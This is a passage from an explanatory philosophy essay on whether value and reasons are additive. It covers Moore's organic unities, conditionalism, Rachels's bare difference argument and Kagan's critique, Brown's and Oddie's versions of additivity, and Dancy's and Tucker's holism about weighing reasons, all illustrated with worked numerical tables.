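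The formula holds for every numbering, because each new term is defined as whatever the smaller terms leave over. Moore's remarks on cruelty give an example with three ingredients. He thinks that enjoying something evil is considerably worse if the person knows that it is evil. Suppose that this knowledge makes no difference to the value of the pleasure alone or the pain alone, but lowers the value of pleasure in pain from −20 to −30. The terms are then +5 for the pleasure, −10 for the pain, 0 for the knowledge, −15 for the pleasure with the pain, and 0 for each of the other two pairs. These add up to −20, so the three-way interaction term is −10.

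The number of terms grows quickly with the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients have 1,024 combinations, and a full description could require ten single contributions and 1,013 interaction terms. Nobody could work out that many values by moral reflection. A usable theory would need rules that make most of the terms zero or generate them from something simpler, and the formula doesn't guarantee that such rules exist. The formula also isn't evidence for any particular view of what is valuable, since it fits all of them.

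We also have to specify how the parts are related. If a man is pleased about a football result while a stranger is in pain, the combination is plausibly worth 5 − 10 = −5, with no interaction. The −15 applies only if he takes pleasure in the stranger's pain.

Interaction terms need only an interval scale, which is less than Moore's sums need. If we add 100 to every number in the table for cruelty, the interaction term is still 80 − 105 − 90 + 100 = −15. The final 100 is the new number for nothing, which the original calculation left out because it was zero. On an ordinal scale the size of the term has no meaning, but the order of the outcomes can still determine its sign. The term is negative for cruelty and positive for Moore's punishment on every numbering that preserves the order. For the consciousness of beauty, some numberings with the same order as the one above make it zero.

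### Where the extra value is located

Moore insists that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, so a part that is worthless by itself remains worthless even in the most valuable whole. Inferring that the part is valuable because the whole is, he says, would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because there are two of them. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, connects this with Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, not its relations to other things. The same view explains Moore's test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine a universe that contains only that thing.

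According to the rival account, conditionalism, the parts themselves change value. Immanuel Kant held that happiness is good only when the happy person has a good will. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers confuse being good as an end with being good unconditionally. If the two are distinct, happiness can be good as an end even though its goodness depends on a condition. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, holds that even intrinsic value can vary with context, and bases his argument on a link between values and reasons. Some writers use "holism" for Moore's account, while others use it for Dancy's.

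Hurka compares the two accounts using two states that are each worth 5 alone and 15 together. On Moore's account, the parts are still worth 5 each, and the whole adds 5 of its own. On the conditional account, one part has risen from 5 to 10. For cruelty, Moore's sum is 5 − 10 − 15 = −20, whereas a conditionalist can say that the pleasure has gone from +5 to −10, which gives −10 − 10 = −20. Hurka points out that the totals can always be made to match, because any value that Moore assigns to the whole can be moved to one of the parts. A utility function over whole outcomes is therefore the same on both accounts.

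The two accounts differ in their explanations, and Hurka thinks each sometimes gives the better one. Moore's account fits deserved pain. If pain became simply good when the sufferer deserved it, the right response would be simple pleasure. Hurka thinks the right response is sombre, mixing satisfaction that justice is being done with regret at the pain. That response makes sense if the pain is still bad and the good is in the combination.

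The conditional account explains an example from Derek Parfit better than Moore's account does. Someone works to preserve Venice, and after his death the city survives because of his efforts. Parfit suggests that this makes his life better than if Venice had been destroyed. Moore would have to assign the extra value to a whole made up of the man's work, the city's later survival and the causal link between them, but the intuition is that the life itself was better.

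Hurka's last example is about whooping cranes. Suppose the existence of cranes is valuable but no number of them could compensate for the absence of humanity. One way to get this result is to give n cranes a total value of 2 − 2^(1−n), which stays below 2 however many cranes there are.

| Cranes | Total value | Conditional account: value of each crane | Moore's account: value of each crane | Moore's account: value of the group as a whole |
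|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.1998 | 1 | −8.002 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 0.002 | 1 | −998 |

On Moore's account, a flock of a thousand cranes has an enormous negative value as a group, which happens to cancel nearly all the value of its members. Hurka calls this hopelessly artificial. It is more natural to think that each crane matters less when there are many others.

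Campbell Brown defends Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), partly by arguing that the conditional account multiplies values needlessly, because it gives a pleasure one value by itself and further values as part of various wholes. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies that Moore's account is no simpler. Suppose A enjoys believing that B admires him, and this pleasure alone is worth +5. Moore can say that the pleasure together with B's real admiration is worth +20, and that the pleasure together with B's loathing is worth −10. But he then has to evaluate a new whole for every attitude B might have, while the conditionalist evaluates one pleasure in as many contexts. Fletcher is right that neither account is simpler here.

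Brown has a better objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* discusses. He asks why, when someone enjoys another person's pain, the pleasure should become bad rather than the pain becoming worse. The conditionalist could equally well leave the pleasure at +5 and lower the pain from −10 to −25, for the same total of −20. Moore doesn't face this choice, because he assigns the −15 to the combination.

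### Can the parts still be measured by adding?

Erik Carlson argues that the conditional account does not make goodness measurable in the same way as length or mass. The account seems to have this advantage because it counts the value that each part has within the whole, and the value of the whole could be the sum of those values.

His argument starts from a condition called monotonicity, under which a is better than b exactly when a together with c is better than b together with c. Additive value requires this condition, because if the value v of every combination is the sum of the values of its parts, then v(a) + v(c) is greater than v(b) + v(c) exactly when v(a) is greater than v(b). Chisholm's example violates the condition. Let a be the contemplation of one painting, c the contemplation of the other, and b the contemplation of the music. By itself, a is better than b, but b with c is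 better than a with c.

A conditionalist can reply that this compares different situations. When someone contemplates both the music and a painting, the variety makes the music more valuable, so b is better than a. Without that combination, a is better than b, and a with c is better than b with c. Monotonicity then holds within each situation, although the order differs between them.

Carlson objects that the only reason to distribute the values this way is to save monotonicity. The variety might just as well raise the value of the painting, or the repetition might lower the value of the second painting. Either would explain why the mixed pair is better, but a would still be better than b, so monotonicity would fail.

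In Danielsson's case, the required distribution is implausible as well as arbitrary. Alf's and Beth's crimes are equally bad if nobody is punished. If Alf is punished, his punishment combined with his own crime is better than his punishment combined with Beth's, so monotonicity requires his crime to be less bad than hers. But punishing Alf doesn't make his crime less bad. If the value of a part changes, it is surely the value of the punishment, which is less bad when the guilty person suffers it. In a world where nobody is punished, the crimes are equally bad, so monotonicity requires the two combinations to be equally bad too. But punishing the innocent is worse than punishing the guilty, whether or not anyone actually does it.

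The conditionalist could avoid this last problem by saying that only things that exist have value. But we constantly compare things that can't exist together, such as Cecil's being happy at noon and his being unhappy at noon. Those comparisons need a scale that covers different situations, which brings back the conflict with monotonicity. If each situation has a separate scale, there are too few combinations to measure anything by adding. For example, with three items and one combination of two of them, many numberings preserve the order, but only some make the combination equal to the sum of its parts. Lengths don't have this problem, because we can combine rods in so many ways that comparing them fixes their lengths once we choose a unit.

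Carlson's argument is no objection to assigning numbers to whole outcomes, since doing so doesn't require monotonicity. But it shows that a conditionalist gains little by making the values of the parts add up to the right total. If we already know that cruelty is worth −20, we can always choose values for the pleasure and the pain that add up to −20, but the sum only restates the value of the whole without explaining or measuring it.

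### Zimmerman's doubts

The examples so far depend on the assumption that an innocent-looking part, such as the sadist's being pleased, has a value of its own. Zimmerman (2015) questions this in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, though he agrees that malicious pleasure is bad. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain. Her pain may be imaginary, so it may not be part of John's state. Zimmerman supposes that the whole is worth −10 and that John's being pleased is worth +5. Moore would then have to add −15 for the whole as a whole.

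Zimmerman wonders whether the −15 could belong to an overlooked part, such as John's having an inappropriate emotion. His main proposal is that the +5 is a mistake. The bare fact that John is pleased, he thinks, is not good, bad or neutral, but "evaluatively inadequate", meaning that it has too little content to have a value. He supports this with a principle that many defenders of organic unities accept: if something is good in itself, it is fitting to welcome it for its own sake. When John enjoys Mary's pain, there is nothing to welcome, not even the fact that he is pleased. If that part has no value, the badness of the whole doesn't conflict with the values of its parts.

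Noah Lemos objects that Zimmerman isn't considering John's pleasure by itself, since he keeps in mind that it might be malicious. Zimmerman replies that being pleased differs from being *just* pleased, which means being pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Being just pleased may well be good, but it isn't part of malicious pleasure, because malicious pleasure is inappropriate. Lemos also argues that John's being pleased is preferable to Jane's being in pain, which would be odd if neither had any value. Zimmerman replies that we prefer it for the sake of the more detailed states to which each belongs, such as a pleasure of a certain length and intensity.

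Zimmerman needs a further rule to prevent double counting. John may be pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down, and also while sitting down and smoking a cigar. These states overlap, so adding −10 for each would count the same pleasure more than once. Zimmerman therefore counts only states with basic value, which have value although none of their parts do. John's pleasure at Mary's pain is basic, but the states that add sitting or smoking are not, because they contain that pleasure as a part.

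Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain. When Jane is pained by Mary's pain, it seems fitting both to approve of Jane's compassion and to regret her suffering. He therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that Jane's suffering is bad even within a good whole. He suggests that another part, her having an appropriate emotion, may be good enough to balance it. He admits that he has no argument for this, though he knows of no good reason to deny it. The suggestion is close to Moore's account, because an emotion is appropriate only in relation to its object. If that relation is counted as a part, what would have been an interaction term becomes another item in the sum.

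Zimmerman leaves open whether organic unities exist, but he thinks Moore was wrong to call their existence certain. He also doubts that much depends on the answer, since both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. His method allows theories on which very small states have value, and also a theory on which only the entire world does. On that last theory there are no separate values to add, so there are no organic unities, however strongly the things in the world affect one another's importance. Whether value is additive may therefore depend on what counts as a part. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that the question matters only for certain ways of dividing wholes.

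## Is additivity a fact about value or about how wholes are divided?

Some influential arguments in ethics rely on an unstated assumption of additivity. Their premise is that two cases differing in a single respect do not differ morally, and their conclusion is that this respect never matters in itself. If value is additive, the inference looks safe, because each factor makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. But if we can make value additive or non-additive just by dividing wholes differently, additivity can't support the inference much, and its failure can't weaken it much.

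### Two drownings

The best-known argument of this kind is in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels 1975), which attacks the rule that doctors may sometimes let patients die but may never kill them. In the first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary.

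Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Since the only difference is that Smith killed and Jones let die, he concludes that this difference has no moral importance in itself. He thinks killing usually seems worse because murderers usually have worse motives than doctors. In a later chapter, also called *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels names his argument from the two cases the Bare Difference Argument. He compares it to a school experiment in which a candle under a glass jar goes out while a similar candle outside keeps burning, so air must affect combustion.

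Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks this assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. Generalizing from the candles could mislead in the same way, because if both wicks were soaked in water, neither candle would burn and air would appear to make no difference.

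Kagan also points out that other pairs of cases give the opposite result. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, describes a mountain rescuer who is driving two people to hospital for life-saving treatment when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, so she may drive on. In the contrasting case, the boulder blocks the road and she can reach the hospital only by pushing it onto Charlie, which is clearly wrong. Someone who concludes from the drowning cases that killing is never worse in itself than letting die could conclude from this pair, by the same reasoning, that it always is.

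One response is to keep the bare-difference method and reject one of the intuitions. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill imagines that Jones is about to gas his young cousin when he notices an unrelated leak that will kill the child anyway. Jones either lets the leak kill the child or repairs it and then releases his own gas, which Hill judges to be at least a bit worse. He thinks Rachels's cases mislead us because only luck separates Smith from Jones, and drawing attention to luck makes different acts look alike. Richard Trammell, quoted by Woollard, gave a simpler explanation, which is that Smith and Jones are so vile that we could easily miss a further difference between them, just as two wines may taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice.

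Warren Quinn replies that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified letting die. This makes the two pairs of cases compatible, even if the reasons simply add up. Suppose the reasons against letting someone die weigh 10, the reasons against killing him weigh 15, and the reasons for saving the rescuer's two passengers weigh 12. She may then drive on but may not push the boulder. In the bathroom, the inheritance justifies nothing, so both acts are wrong. Killing adds 5 in every case but changes the verdict only on the mountain. Kagan is therefore right that we can't infer from one pair of verdicts that a factor never matters, but the verdicts don't prove that the weights don't add up.

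### Adding without counting twice

Brown suggests that Kagan's target should be called the naive additive fallacy, because a more careful kind of additivity doesn't support contrast arguments at all. He uses an example that Graham Oddie based on Kant. If a person is virtuous, it is better that she is happy, but if she is vicious, it is better that she is unhappy. Brown gives the four outcomes these values:

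| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 |

Someone using a contrast argument against this view would say that the first two outcomes differ only in her happiness, and so do the last two, so happiness must make the same difference in both pairs. But in the table, happiness adds 2 for the virtuous person and subtracts 2 for the vicious one.

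The parts in this example are propositions. One proposition is part of another if the second entails the first, so "she is virtuous" is part of "she is virtuous and happy". Naive additivity requires the value of "X and Y" to be the value of X plus the value of Y, for any two propositions. Let Y be X itself. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so the value of X must equal twice itself, which is true only of zero. Every proposition therefore has value zero, and nothing is better than anything else. Naive additivity conflicts with the Kantian view only because it conflicts with every view on which some things are better than others.

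The mistake is to count shared content more than once. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. Brown's version of additivity sums only parts that don't overlap, so the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of "not X, or Y". This last statement contains whatever Y adds to X and none of X's own content.

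The smallest parts are propositions that rule out exactly one outcome each. For example, "she is vicious or unhappy" rules out only that she is virtuous and happy. Each outcome entails three of these four propositions, all except the one that rules it out, and its value must be the sum of their values. We can work backwards from the outcomes to find values that fit:

1. Add the values of the four outcomes: 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12.
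2. Each smallest proposition contributes to three outcomes, so 12 is three times the total for the smallest propositions. Their total is 4.
3. Each outcome is worth this total minus the value of the proposition that rules it out. That proposition is therefore worth 4 minus the value of the outcome.

| Smallest proposition | Outcome it rules out | Derived value |
|---|---|---|
| Vicious or unhappy | Virtuous and happy (6) | −2 |
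| Vicious or happy | Virtuous and unhappy (4) | 0 |
| Virtuous or happy | Vicious and unhappy (2) | 2 |
| Virtuous or unhappy | Vicious and happy (0) | 4 |

If she is virtuous and happy, the last three propositions are true, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, as required. "Virtuous" consists of the last two propositions and is worth 6, while "happy" consists of the middle two and is worth 2. Adding these gives 8, which is too high by 2 because it counts "virtuous or happy" twice.

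The same method works for any finite set of two or more outcomes, whatever their values. With n outcomes, each proposition's value is the total value of the outcomes divided by n − 1, minus the value of the outcome that the proposition rules out. So additivity in this sense doesn't exclude any assignment of values to whole outcomes.

Additivity can exclude some assignments of value when combined with other principles. Some philosophers believe that if a proposition is good, its negation must be equally bad. In the example, "virtuous and happy" is worth 6, but its negation, "vicious or unhappy", is worth −2. Brown shows that this principle and additivity together require the values of the outcomes to add up to zero. Subtracting their average, 3, from each value gives 3, 1, −1 and −3, which meet this requirement. This preserves the order of the outcomes and the differences between them, but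 it makes the best outcome three times as good as the second instead of one and a half times. Anyone who objects to that change can keep additivity and reject the principle about negations.

### What the derived values leave out

One objection is that the derived values don't explain anything. Nobody would conclude that "she is vicious or unhappy" is worth −2 by thinking about it. The number comes entirely from the values of the four outcomes. If we added 100 to the value of each outcome, the derived value would rise to about 31, and a bad part would become a good one although nothing about virtue or happiness had changed.

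Brown accepts that explanation is a separate question from whether the totals match, which is the question he is discussing. He finds it very implausible that the smallest propositions explain the value of everything else, since they contain the least information. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint, but it means that his result doesn't help, and isn't meant to help, anyone who wanted to build the value of a life or a world out of the values of its parts. He concludes that additivity doesn't matter for propositions.

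He argues that it doesn't matter because most propositions are incomplete, meaning that they can't be true without some more specific proposition also being true. If someone tells you that you will either win the lottery or be killed, whether you should welcome the news depends on which will happen. Or suppose we can make a person happy without knowing whether she is virtuous. On Brown's numbers, we would gain 2 if she is virtuous and lose 2 if she is vicious, so whether we should do it depends on which is more likely. The derived values of "happy" and "unhappy", which are both 2, don't affect the decision.

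Physical parts are different, because they can exist alone. Brown imagines a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. Neither half contains the contrast, so each may be rather dull when hung separately. Suppose each half alone is worth 1 and the whole painting is worth 10. We can't assign 5 to each half by dividing the 10, because the value of a half on its own is a separate question. That value can matter in practice, since a painter who thinks her picture is bad but one part of it is good has a reason to crop it. Additivity is a substantive claim here, and Brown thinks it is quite implausible.

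He makes the same point about songs, which are abstract but have parts that a band can perform separately. This suggests that his argument does not affect many of Moore's examples, since someone can be in pain without anybody enjoying it, and someone can be pleased without anybody being in pain. The interaction term for cruelty compares four whole outcomes, so it stays at −15 even if we can find values for smaller propositions that add up to the right totals. The Kantian example also has an interaction term, because happiness adds 2 in one case and −2 in the other, and Brown's derived values do not change that difference of 4.

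### Choosing independent factors

In 2001, Oddie proposed a stricter kind of additivity, which Brown restates. It starts with factors, such as character, and the features each factor can take, such as virtuous and vicious. There must be at least two factors, which together specify every outcome, and they must be independent, meaning that every feature of one is compatible with every feature of the others. Value is additive in Oddie's sense if, for at least one such set of factors, the value of every outcome is the sum of the values of its features.

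The Kantian view isn't additive if the factors are character and happiness. But Oddie also considers a different pair, character and desert, where a person gets what she deserves if she is virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Give virtue 4, getting what one deserves 2, and the opposite features 0:

| | Gets what she deserves | Doesn't get what she deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4 + 2 = 6 (happy) | 4 + 0 = 4 (unhappy) |
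| Vicious | 0 + 2 = 2 (unhappy) | 0 + 0 = 0 (happy) |

These are the original four values, and this time the parts have a plausible moral meaning. Not every pair of factors works. With happiness and desert, getting what she deserves raises the value from 0 to 6 if she is happy but lowers it from 4 to 2 if she is unhappy.

Unlike Brown's condition, Oddie's rules out some views about whole outcomes. One is the view he calls absolutism, on which being virtuous and happy is better than the other three outcomes, and those three are equally good. Suppose we describe the best outcome by two features, X and Y, from any pair of independent factors. If Y is absent, adding X makes no difference, because the outcomes with and without X are both among the three equal ones. If the value of an outcome were the sum of the values of its features, adding X would also make no difference when Y is present. But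 adding X to Y gives the best outcome, which is better than Y without X, so absolutism isn't additive in Oddie's sense.

This result requires the factors to be independent. Suppose we list virtue, happiness and desert as three separate factors, although any two of them determine the third, and we score 2 for each that is present and −1 for each that is absent. A virtuous and happy person has all three, for a total of 6. In each of the other outcomes exactly one is present, for a total of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so absolutism can again be expressed as a sum.

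Brown objects that Oddie's requirements are arbitrary. They require the number of outcomes to equal the number of ways of choosing one feature from each factor, which is a product of whole numbers greater than 1. Five is prime, so if there are exactly five morally distinct outcomes, no set of factors qualifies and no assignment of values counts as additive. This is a good objection to using the requirements as a definition of additivity, because whether a total is the sum of its parts shouldn't depend on whether the number of outcomes is prime. Still, people who list the things that matter usually hope for factors like the ones Oddie requires, which can vary freely and always count for the same amount.

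Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, treats that hope as a rule for thinking about value. He likes cycling and listening to music, but he dislikes doing both at once. He dislikes the combination because he can't focus on either activity, so he concludes that he must also care about focus, not that his values fail to add up. On his view, an apparent failure of additivity shows that we haven't yet found what ultimately matters, and he thinks that in Kant's case the missing value is desert. *Atomism About Value* (2004) defends a related view, that the value of anything ultimately depends on simple features whose contribution is always the same.

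This is often good advice, but if we can always add another value, no example could count against additivity. Schwarz accepts that his hypothesis is compatible with any values for complete outcomes, because in the worst case we can treat the complete outcome as the only thing that matters. So we learn something about value from a new division only if we have some other reason to believe in the new factor. Desert passes this test, since many people already think it matters whether people get what they deserve. Cruelty is less promising. We can preserve the order of Moore's four outcomes by deducting 2 for pain and adding 1 if exactly one of the pleasure and the pain occurs. The totals are 1 for the pleasure alone, 0 for nothing, −1 for the pain alone and −2 for pleasure in pain. But nobody thinks it is good in itself that exactly one of two things occurs.

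Schwarz adds that the real constraint is separability, and that addition is then a choice of scale. But separability guarantees a sum only under certain technical conditions, and a reader's comment on the post points out that one of them may fail in cases like Kant's. This condition requires that if two outcomes differ in only one component, varying that component can produce an outcome equal in value to any outcome ranked between them. Suppose that a person's happiness and desert together form one component, and that what happens to deserving people always matters more than what happens to undeserving people. The available values may then fall into two separate ranges, and no level of happiness for either kind of person would match an outcome in the gap. Separability would then not guarantee a sum, though the reader suggests that adding possible outcomes to fill the gap might solve the problem.

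### Changing the scale

We can change the numbers as well as the choice of parts. Suppose the value of a life is its quality multiplied by its length in decades.

| | 2 decades | 8 decades |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Quality 4 | 8 | 32 |

The higher quality adds 4 to the short life and 16 to the long one, so the values aren't sums of separate contributions from quality and length. But logarithms turn this product into a sum, as they did with wealth and height. In base 2, the first row becomes 2 and 4 and the second becomes 3 and 5, so higher quality adds 1 to either life. If only the order of the values is real, the interaction between quality and length came from the choice of scale. But if quality really makes four times as much difference to the long life, the interaction is real and the logarithms hide it.

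No such change of scale makes Kant's view additive when the factors are character and happiness. Happiness makes things better when character is good and worse when it is bad. Forgiveness reverses in a similar way in the ranking of apologies, and no order-preserving rescaling can remove such a reversal.

Absolutism also remains non-additive under any order-preserving rescaling, although it contains no reversal. Happiness makes the outcome better if the person is virtuous and makes no difference if the person is vicious. Since equally good outcomes must keep equal numbers, happiness would have to add something in the first case and nothing in the second, which a sum does not allow. For two factors with two features each, some order-preserving numbering is a sum if and only if each factor always helps, always harms or never matters. With more factors or more features per factor, a ranking can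 meet this condition and still not be a sum on any scale.

This also answers a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kagan, which is why moral factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. The choice hardly matters for Rachels's inference. If killing multiplied the badness of an act by any number other than 1, Smith's act would differ in badness from Jones's, unless their badness was otherwise zero. So if the two drownings are equally bad, a rule of multiplication also implies that killing is no worse than letting die in other cases. Rachels's inference fails only if a factor can matter in some cases and make no difference in others, and that would be a failure of additivity on any scale.

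Taking logarithms turns the product of a life's quality and length into a sum, but this is impossible when some lives have zero or negative quality. If a life's quality is zero, its length makes no difference to its value, and if its quality is negative, a longer life is worse. No other order-preserving scale would turn these values into a sum either.

We can now separate the examples by what it would take to turn them into sums.

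| Example | Does a new scale make it a sum? | Do new parts make it a sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality times length, both positive | Yes | Not needed |
| Happiness and virtue on Kant's view | No | Yes, character and desert |
| Absolutism | No | Only if the parts can overlap or depend on one another |
| Two dull halves of a good painting | Yes, if only the order is real | No, if the question is about these halves |

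Suppose the left half of a painting is very good alone, and the right half is fairly good alone but clashes with it, so that the whole painting is worse than the left half by itself. Hanging the right half on an empty wall is an improvement, but adding it to the left half makes things worse. No new scale can remove that reversal, and we can't remove it by saying the halves were never the real parts, since each can hang alone.

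## If reasons change weight with context, can they still be weighed in numbers?

The right half of that painting improves an empty wall but spoils the left half. Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something, behave in much the same way. He argues that a kitchen scale is a bad model for weighing one reason against another. The weight of a reason can depend on what accompanies it, whereas a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale.

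Dancy argues for holism, which is the denial of atomism. According to atomism, if a feature counts for or against an act in one situation, it counts in the same direction and with equal weight wherever else it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* lists three kinds of case that Dancy uses to support holism. A promise normally gives you a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps it gives you none if someone coerced you into making it. That people would enjoy something is normally a reason to help them do it, but if what they enjoy is humiliating others, it is a reason not to help. Someone's need for help gives you a stronger reason to act if you are the only person around, and a weaker one if the trouble is their own fault.

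Reasons for belief can also change with context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy points out that if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

An atomist can reply that these examples describe the reasons too briefly. Perhaps the full reason is that you made a promise, nobody coerced you, and the promised act isn't immoral, and this longer reason never changes weight. Dancy answers that the absence of coercion only allows the promise to count, and doesn't itself count in favour of keeping it. This seems right about how we think, since nobody keeps a promise *because* it was uncoerced. But the argument is about which facts should be called reasons, and both sides can still agree about what to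 do in every case.

### Switches and dimmers

Holists have names for the ways context affects a reason. A disabler, such as coercion, stops something from being a reason when it normally would be one. An enabler makes something a reason when it otherwise would not be. Sentience may be an enabler, if benefits to beavers give us reasons and benefits to bacteria do not. An amplifier makes a reason weightier, and an attenuator makes it less weighty.

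We can write this as a formula:

weight in context = s × m × b

Here b is the weight of a consideration that is switched on but not yet modified. The switch s is 1 or 0. The multiplier m is greater than 1 for an amplifier, between 0 and 1 for an attenuator, and negative for a reason that changes direction. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Consideration and context | b | s | m | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
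| A promise, freely made | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A promise made under coercion | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone needs help, and only you can give it | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Someone needs help through their own fault | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Someone would enjoy humiliating people | 4 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to interpret artificial neurons, adding reasons to combine them and multiplying to attenuate them.

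The formula shows that holists can give reasons numerical weights, but can't give each reason a single weight for all contexts. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, adds that Dancy's contrast with butter is misleading, because physical weight varies with context too. An object weighs less in space than on Earth, but scales still work because the conditions are the same for everything on them. Tucker likewise lets the context fix each reason's weight before he weighs the reasons against each other.

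Tucker's main argument for holism concerns a man who can save either his wife or two strangers, and is morally permitted to save his wife. Suppose that each life weighs 10. A holist can say that the marriage doubles the weight of the reason to save her (2 × 10 = 20). An atomist can say that the marriage is a further reason (10 + 10 = 20). As with the rival accounts of cruelty, the totals are the same, so they can't show which account is correct. Tucker therefore considers what the man would be thinking. On the atomist's account, he should think that he ought to save the strangers if he were losing only his wife, but that he would also be losing his marriage. Tucker rightly finds this comically awkward. But an atomist could avoid it by treating a wife's survival and a stranger's survival as different considerations, each with a constant weight.

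### Adding the weights

Even when the context is fixed, we can't always find the total weight of the reasons for or against an act by adding up the weights of every reason someone might mention. In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose heat alone has a weight of 6 against running, rain alone has 5, and the two together have 3. Adding the separate weights would give 11 instead of 3.

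The common reply is that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so misery is the fundamental reason and the others derive from it. We should weigh the misery of running in that weather, which is 3, and add nothing for the heat or the rain.

Overlapping reasons cause a different problem. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. Neither reason derives from the other, but adding them counts some of the pain twice. Tucker replies in *The Weight of Reasons* that we can't simply add overlapping physical weights either, since a phone and the processor inside it together weigh only as much as the phone. If we weigh the top 60% of the phone and the bottom 60%, we have to subtract the weight of the middle 20%, which we counted twice, to get the phone's total weight. Brown's version of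 additivity avoids double counting among propositions in a similar way.

Tucker therefore limits addition to the non-redundant weights of fundamental reasons in a given context. Under a closely related principle, which the encyclopedia calls Restricted Addition, the weights of non-overlapping fundamental reasons add up if all conditions and modifiers are held fixed and the reasons support a maximal option. A maximal option is an act specified so fully that no further choice remains.

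This principle also has to handle cases where each further benefit matters a little less. If an act would benefit only Bert, the reason for it weighs 10, and the same is true of Ernie. If it would benefit both, the reasons together weigh 18, not 20. Bert's benefit doesn't overlap with Ernie's, and both are fundamental. Tucker's solution is that each benefit attenuates the other, so each weighs 9 and they add up to 18. He concludes that holism protects addition instead of threatening it.

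Dalia Drai had already objected that someone who can choose the modifiers freely can explain away any counterexample. This is a serious worry, since 10 + 8 would also have given the right total. Tucker replies that modifiers have to work in the same way across many cases, so a bad choice will have implausible consequences elsewhere. We can test this on his own example. Suppose each additional beneficiary lowers the weight of everyone's benefit by 1. The rule gives 18 for two people, as required, and 30 for six people at 5 each. For seven people at 4 each it gives only 28, so benefiting a seventh person would weaken the case for the act, which is a good reason to reject the rule. But this tests only the rule and not addition, which can accommodate any total for Bert and Ernie.

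### Keeling's dilemma

A less flexible version of addition gives each reason the same weight in every context and adds the weights to determine what one ought to do. Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that this version can't give the right verdicts in two ordinary kinds of case.

In the first kind of case, one ought to act only if two factors are both present. For example, a witness should affirm that he saw the defendant plotting against the state only if this would be both honest and just, so honesty isn't enough if the state is illegitimate. In the second kind, either factor is enough. You might have promised your grandmother that you would give money to the homeless if you could afford it, and giving to the person in front of you would also be kind. Either reason alone would mean that you ought to give.

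Keeling scores each factor 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies the score by the factor's weight, and adds the results. If only the first factor is present, the total is w₁ − w₂. If only the second is present, the total is the negative of that, w₂ − w₁. In both kinds of case, the verdict has to be the same whichever factor is present alone, which is possible only if both totals are 0. The model then gives the wrong verdict about the witness if a total of 0 is enough, and about the money if it isn't.

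Keeling considers several repairs:

- **Changing the threshold from case to case.** This looks circular, because what distinguishes the two kinds of case is the very verdicts that the threshold should explain. Ranking the reasons to break ties doesn't help either. If a court asks whether you saw both defendants enter the bank, you should say yes only if you saw both, but if it asks whether you saw either, one is enough. The two facts are the same in each case.
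- **Giving reasons a range of weights.** If the reasons in favour must win on every precise weighting, the model handles only the first kind of case. If one weighting is enough, it handles only the second.
- **Scoring an absent factor 0 instead of −1.** The model then handles only the second kind, and only if a total of 0 isn't enough.
- **Adding a constant to the total.** A negative constant suits the first kind and a positive one the second. Keeling objects that the constant would be an extra reason that we don't notice when we deliberate.

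The last objection is weaker than it looks, because we often do notice other reasons. Suppose each reason in favour of an act scores 10 when present and 0 when absent. If losing the money weighs 5 against giving it away, either reason in favour outweighs the loss. If testimony might send someone to prison, and this weighs 15 against testifying, it takes both honesty and justice to outweigh it. Keeling's theorem applies only if these other reasons balance exactly, and he sees no obvious reason to think that they don't in his examples. But prison and the loss of money are obvious reasons to think that they don't. If nothing at all counted against an act, a single reason in its favour would surely be enough.

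### Deriving weights from a value function

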